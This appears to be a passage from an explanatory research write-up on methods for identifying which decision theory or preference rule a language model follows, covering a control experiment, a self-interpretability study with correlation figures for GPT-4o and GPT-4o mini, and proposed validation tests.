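As a control, researchers could train a second copy of Kimi to defect against unrelated players, where CDT and EDT agree. If it also came to endorse CDT, the association would be the better explanation. They could also test both copies on unfamiliar problems that name no theory and don't resemble a well-known puzzle. The original researchers say their result shows that their training *can* shift a model toward CDT, but that ordinary training on many-agent tasks could have a much weaker effect.

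### Recovering a known rule

Nobody knows which rule an ordinary model follows, so it is hard to tell whether a method for identifying the rule works. Researchers can test the method by installing a known rule in a model and checking whether the method recovers it, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* did for risk attitudes.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with preferences over several attributes. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without revealing the weights. They then asked the models for 50 new choices per character, estimated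 the weights from these by logistic regression, and separately asked the models to state the weights.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated weights and weights the model stated | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Estimated weights and weights stated by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

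The first row shows that the choices revealed most of what the researchers had installed. The shortfall from 1 could mean that the models learned the weights imperfectly or that 50 choices were too few to estimate them well. Running the same regression on simulated choices that follow the installed weights exactly would show how much of the shortfall comes from estimation.

The result in the second row supports asking models about their own rules, but not relying on the answers. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and they never stated weights in the same conversation as a choice. Their reports therefore contained information about how they chose, though considerably less than their choices did.

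The same approach could test methods for identifying decision theories. Researchers could train separate models on the choices that CDT, EDT and FDT recommend, without naming the theories, and give the models to an analyst who doesn't know which is which. They would first need to use new problems to check that each model had learned its theory and not just the training answers. Kimi could not serve as the CDT model, because its training rewarded defection in one kind of game, which doesn't establish what rule it learned.

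The test should also include models that follow none of the listed theories, such as one that takes one box out of habit. Suppose a method labels 90% of the EDT-trained models as EDT, but also gives that label to 60% of the habitual one-boxers. The label would favor EDT over habit by only 1.5 to 1, and a researcher who tested only the EDT-trained models would miss this.
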